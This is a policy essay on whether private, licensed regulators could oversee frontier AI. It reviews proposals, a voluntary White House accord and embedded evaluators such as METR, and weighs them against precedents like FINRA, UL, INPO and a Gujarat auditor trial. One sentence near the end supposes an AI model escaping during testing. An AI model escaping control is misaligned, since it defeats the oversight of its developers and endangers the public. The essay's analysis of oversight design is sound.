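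Having only one body would prevent developers from choosing a lenient regulator, which was possible under Ball's 2025 plan. Leicht's first objection to Ball was that developers could opt out, which they could not do once participation was compulsory. But tests tied to a release would not necessarily cover a model that a company uses only internally. Google and the other large developers would also fund the body that tests their models.

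Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, would oversee the new body. Fortune (2026) explained that no other federal agency has a law expressly allowing it to hand powers to self-regulatory organizations and supervise them.

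The most detailed criticism came from the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Its three authors include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI advisor at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They thought a body of this kind could be reasonable, but identified five unsolved problems:

- **Independence:** Companies would fund their own evaluator, much as bond issuers paid the credit-rating agencies that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.
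- **National security:** The body would have early access to every leading model, which would make it a prime target for spies. Some of its findings might themselves be security secrets.
- **Legitimacy:** Allied governments would be reluctant to accept an American body funded by industry. The public would not trust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.
- **Access and talent:** Evaluators currently see what each company chooses to show them, one release at a time, and most of the people able to test frontier models work in the private sector.
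- **Measurement:** There is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a certificate issued on one day says little about a system that changes afterwards.

The last two problems would affect Ball's regulators just as much, and so would the first if developers paid them. To protect independence, the Council on Foreign Relations piece suggests using only money from outside the industry to decide what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would protect the standards better than a rule about board seats, if somebody outside the industry agreed to pay. The piece's point about public trust is harder to reconcile with Ball's approach. He deliberately keeps his regulators out of economic disputes, but many people may care more about those disputes than about the risks the regulators would measure.

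Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026. The administration's next public step, in September, was an agreement that left the companies to police themselves.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, signed a voluntary accord. The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes its main terms. Each company would set up internal controls and work with an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work. A committee of the company's board would then review the auditor's reports.

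Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise. Under the text, the steps could become law "over time". Amodei said that day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that by early December the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. The companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews, so the auditors are due to be in place before the standards for the controls they will assess.

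The accord resembles the first stage of Ball's 2026 plan in that outsiders check whether a company's own safeguards work. But it lacks the license, and under its published terms the auditor's reports stay with the board of the company that hired the auditor. Six large companies looking for auditors at once could still help the field grow.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by contract. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Ball has advised, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) likened them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is generous, since bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot remove them. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators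 have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

METR's work on Anthropic shows how much these redactions can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used internal company data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is good evidence that an assessor with inside access can still contradict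 the company.

But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be a sound reason, but readers still have to take much of METR's estimate on trust. Ball's proposed commission could use its investigative power to demand the missing evidence and judge whether the redactions were justified.

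## Did private regulators make past industries safer?

People who want a private regulator for AI most often point to FINRA. Fathom cites it, Thomas (2026) proposed an AI version in April, and Google adopted the structure in a policy framework that June. Ball relies much less on precedent. His 2025 paper does not base its argument on FINRA or UL, the laboratory whose mark appears on American electrical goods, though he has mentioned FINRA in his newsletter as a private body that works. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Putting Private AI Governance into Action* (2025), he warned that comparing AI with cars, airplanes or nuclear weapons limits what policymakers can imagine, partly because the people who govern advanced AI will have advanced AI to help them.

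When asked for an example of a working regulatory market, Ball named London's Alternative Investment Market (AIM), a stock market for smaller companies. Each AIM company must hire a nominated adviser, which decides whether the company is fit to list and monitors it afterwards. These advisers compete for clients, as Ball's regulators would. *Post-Listing Performance and Private Sector Regulation* (Gerakos, Lang and Maffett, 2013) found that AIM companies earned investors lower returns and failed more often than similar companies on traditionally regulated exchanges. But *IPO Survival in a Reputational Market* (Espenlaub, Khurshed and Mohamed, 2012) found that AIM survival rates were close to those in North America, and that companies with reputable advisers lasted about two years longer than the rest.

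### FINRA and the stockbrokers

Unlike Ball's 2025 plan, FINRA doesn't let brokers opt out or choose a rival regulator. Federal law requires brokerage firms to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, as the Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA* explains. At the end of 2024 it oversaw 3,249 firms and about 634,500 individual brokers, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure*.

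FINRA gets most of its money from fees on the firms it oversees, and its board includes industry and public members, according to its *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026). The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and disciplinary decisions. It also began 21 inspections of FINRA's programs in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, according to *Securities Regulation* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) tracked about 1.2 million advisers registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those had offended more than once. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry within a year, often at firms that employed more offenders.

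FINRA's record is poor, but a government agency might have done no better. About 11 percent of advisers registered only with FINRA had some disclosure on file, such as a customer dispute, a criminal case or a bankruptcy, compared with 12 percent of those registered only with the SEC. The comparison is rough because the two groups do different work and a more watchful regulator would uncover more problems.

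Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2024), in *Regulatory Leakage Among Financial Advisors*, came closer to measuring FINRA's own effect. In 2018 and 2019, FINRA proposed rules that would make it costly for firms to employ brokers with bad records. The study compared the targeted brokers with similarly qualified colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and year, whom the rules did not target. The proposals caused thousands of high-risk brokers to leave FINRA's system, so a private regulator's rules can have a real effect.

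However, 98 percent of the targeted brokers who left were still registered with state regulators to sell insurance. Brokers in general were more likely to make this move where the state insurance regulator was more lenient, and most who made it could still sell annuities, a common retirement investment. The lenient regulators were government agencies, so both public and private regulators can have this problem. It arises when people can choose between a strict regulator and a lax one, and Ball's 2025 plan would give AI developers that choice.

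FINRA has also become less private. An August 2026 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how a 1934 law left stock exchanges to govern themselves but let the SEC step in if needed. After gaps appeared, Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975. A federal appeals court has also found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case.

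According to the article, the same would happen to an AI regulator with the power to keep companies out of the market. The government would have to supervise it closely, and it would lose much of the speed that was the reason for making it private. Cato proposes separate private bodies for cyber, biological and other risks, each under an agency with expertise in the field, and would leave any decision to block a model to the government. These bodies resemble the specialized auditors Ball suggested in 2026. Ball's voluntary version might face fewer constitutional objections, since a developer that lost its certificate could keep operating.

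Even with this oversight, some critics think FINRA answers to nobody. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued that its monopoly shields it from scrutiny. At a House hearing in March 2026, members of both parties questioned whether it should exist at all (Rozen, 2026, *Lawmakers Question Finra’s Authority as Investor Group Warns of Arbitration Changes*).

### UL and electrical fires

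UL began in Chicago in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau and took the name Underwriters' Laboratories in 1901. Its founder, William Merrill, was an electrical inspector who had worked on the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair. Fire insurers funded his laboratory because they had to pay for fire damage.

A manufacturer pays UL to test samples of a product against a published standard. The tests for a circuit breaker include overloading it to see whether it cuts the current in time. If the samples pass, UL lists the product and the manufacturer may print the UL mark on it. UL's inspectors then visit the factory unannounced to check that it is still making the same product.

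No federal law requires a UL mark on a household toaster, but a manufacturer would struggle to sell one without it. Insurers and large retailers look for the mark, and local inspectors who enforce electrical codes generally accept UL-listed equipment. Federal workplace rules require many kinds of electrical equipment to be certified by a laboratory that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) recognizes. Since 1988, OSHA has also recognized several of UL's competitors.

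This may be the closest American parallel to Ball's licensed private regulators. The laboratories compete, manufacturers pay them, and a public agency can withdraw its recognition. The system has attracted clients even though certification gives manufacturers no safe harbor from lawsuits.

Nobody appears to have isolated UL's effect on fires. American home fires have roughly halved since 1980, but over the same period smoke alarms spread, building codes improved and fewer people smoked. Testing plausibly helped, since a breaker that fails an overload test is obviously dangerous.

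The Federal Pacific case shows how the system can fail. From the 1950s to the 1980s, Federal Pacific Electric sold millions of circuit breakers with the UL mark. In 1980 its new parent company disclosed that Federal Pacific had obtained many of its UL listings through deceptive practices. The Consumer Product Safety Commission investigated but closed the case in 1983 without deciding whether the breakers were hazardous, citing its limited budget. A New Jersey court later found that the company had committed consumer fraud.

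Jesse Aronstein, an engineer who tested the breakers for decades, and Richard Lowry estimated in *Estimating Fire Losses Associated With Circuit Breaker Malfunction* (2012) that the breakers cause about 2,800 fires and 13 deaths a year. That estimate depends on assumptions about how often breakers need to trip. Still, a company had deceived an experienced laboratory about a simple device that had an agreed test, and the public agency meant to back up the laboratory lacked the money to settle the question.

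### Nuclear power and chemicals

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the utilities' chief executives, who see how their plants compare. The industry's own insurer considers the grades too.

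Joseph Rees wrote a history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s, and Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement in how utilities ran their plants.

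Rees also describes a case in which INPO could not get a company to act until the government stepped in. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board for changes, and the company's top executives soon left.

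INPO's effect is hard to measure because every American nuclear utility belongs to it, which leaves no comparison group. The NRC was also tightening its own rules at the time. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill nevertheless recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. It wanted the institute to supplement stronger public regulation and to be independent of the industry's lobbying group, but the industry put its new safety center inside that group.

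The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a better test because many companies stayed out. The American trade association launched it in 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but for years nobody from outside checked, and the association did not expel members that fell short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found that members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly.

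Membership might not have caused this, since dirtier companies were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They used the characteristics of an owner's other plants to predict whether the owner would join, then used that prediction to estimate the effect of joining. Plants in the program released 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than equivalent plants outside it. The method works only if the other plants' characteristics affect a plant's pollution solely through the owner's decision to join, which is hard to verify.

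The same two economists got a quite different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) used a similar method and estimated that membership cut accidents by about 69 percent. One likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and hurts its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. Even without penalties, a private program may help companies do what already serves their interests, but it may do little for people outside the company.

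Misuse of an AI model is more like pollution in this respect. If a criminal uses a model to defraud strangers, the victims bear the loss unless they can recover it from the developer, which Ball's safe harbor would usually prevent. A model that escapes during testing is closer to an explosion, and Ball would leave the developer liable for it.

### Inspectors who compete for clients

Responsible Care had no independent inspectors, but Ball's plan depends on them. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits, and drivers choose the garage. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and when they failed a car, they were more likely to lose the customer.

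The study controlled for many features of the cars, but it did not assign competitors at random, so some of the difference could reflect the drivers or cars in areas with more competing garages. The state also limited what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways left to compete. AI certifiers could compete on price or technical skill, which might reduce the temptation to be lenient. But a developer facing large lawsuits might care much more about passing than about the fee.

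The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in Gujarat, India. The state required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who sent their measurements to the public regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues conducted with that regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept the usual system, and the rest switched to a new one.

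| | Usual system | Trial system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Technicians who repeated a random sample of measurements |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the trial system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. Plants under that system also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut the most.

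This trial is stronger evidence than any of the other studies here because it used random assignment. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because it introduced most of them together. It also took place under a regulator that could close a plant, so honest reports had consequences.

For AI certification, the result suggests that a ban like SB 813's on openly buying a good report is too weak while companies still choose their own auditors. Ball's proposal to threaten regulators with losing their licenses would help only if somebody repeated enough of their tests to notice false results. A commission could copy Gujarat more directly by collecting fees from developers and choosing their auditors itself. Developers would lose the choice of regulator that Ball hoped would drive innovation, but auditors could still compete to join the commission's list.

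### Standards that succeeded without a mandate

Mueller and Yoo (2025) make the strongest general case for private standards in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They argue that critics compare private bodies with an ideal government, when real agencies are also slow, short of experts and influenced by industry. In their view, private standards are usually the better of two flawed options because companies can try several and drop those that fail.

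Supporters of private governance have good examples from computing. In the 1980s, many governments backed a set of network standards that an international committee had designed in advance. A looser group of engineers, the Internet Engineering Task Force, approved a standard only after seeing it work in real software. The committee's design proved too complicated, and the internet now runs on the engineers' standards. In the 1990s, the US government also tried to standardize the Clipper chip, which would have given police access to encrypted messages. A researcher found serious security flaws in it, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

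These cases show that governments can choose technical standards badly. They are weaker evidence about safety, because companies must follow internet standards for their products to connect to anything, but may save money by ignoring safety standards. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge this difference and give the example of standards against biased algorithms, which may bring no quick benefit to a company that complies.

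They answer that companies will still adopt such standards because they fear public anger, new regulation and lawsuits under existing law. If industry wrote weak rules while academics and civil society groups wrote strong ones, a company that picked the weak rules would look bad. That pressure could work on famous AI companies, but it did not stop Responsible Care's members from polluting more, even though the Bhopal disaster had damaged the chemical industry's reputation.

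The answer also counts against Ball's safe harbor, because if fear of lawsuits helps make private standards work, the law should not remove it as soon as a company gets certified. Mueller and Yoo would let a company use its compliance as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. The version of SB 813 that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 treats audits in much the same way.

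### Whether private regulators need the state

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argue that private governance has lasted only with state backing. They point out that FINRA works under the SEC and that private fire codes have force because state fire marshals adopt them into law. They also say that ICANN, the nonprofit that manages internet addresses, works under delegation from the US government. They argue that only government can set rules for everyone, decide who is liable and take away a private regulator's license. Fathom has an interest in this conclusion because it promotes licensed verifiers.

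UL and INPO largely fit the argument. UL relied first on insurers and later on codes and workplace rules, and Peach Bottom's owner ignored INPO until the NRC acted. But the word "only" is too strong. ICANN has kept working since the US government gave up its contract with it in 2016. Chemical plants outside Responsible Care faced the same safety laws as its members, so if the accident study is right, the private program achieved something the law had not.

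The record suggests that private regulators can work without much government help when companies gain from complying, as they do with internet standards or preventing explosions at their own plants. When outsiders bear most of the harm, someone, such as an agency, a court or an insurer, has to penalize noncompliance. The evidence gives little reason to expect the regulators' clients to do this by choosing a strict regulator.

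### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, and they share a fear that one disaster could bring harsh rules on everyone. That should make peer pressure more effective than it was in the large and varied chemical industry. But nuclear utilities in INPO's early years mostly had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing a neighboring utility how they ran a plant. AI developers compete for customers and guard their methods closely.

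Having few companies also makes Gujarat's system harder to copy. A regulator can choose at random from many auditors who know how to measure smoke, but only a handful of organizations can evaluate a frontier model, and some already work for the developers. A single body, as in Hassabis's plan, would make random assignment unnecessary, but there would be no competitor to expose its mistakes. A commission could instead rotate the few qualified auditors and pay others to repeat parts of their work.

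Checking auditors by repeating their work requires something definite to measure. The Gujarat technicians could return to a chimney and take a reading to compare with the auditor's. If two AI evaluators disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, there may be no agreed way to tell which is right, so a lenient certifier could appear to be just using a different method. UL's factory visits work because a circuit breaker is supposed to stay the same from month to month, but AI models change rapidly, which makes disagreements even harder to settle because the developer may have updated the model before the second evaluator tests it.

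Insurers may also be slower to help than they were with electricity. They paid for Merrill's laboratory when electric lighting was still fairly new, so a short history of losses need not stop them. But electrical fires were common and mostly small, which gave insurers plenty of claims to learn from, while the worst AI harms could be rare and enormous. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable. Ball's safe harbor would clarify liability, but it would also remove most misuse claims against certified developers, giving their insurers less reason to check how careful those developers are.
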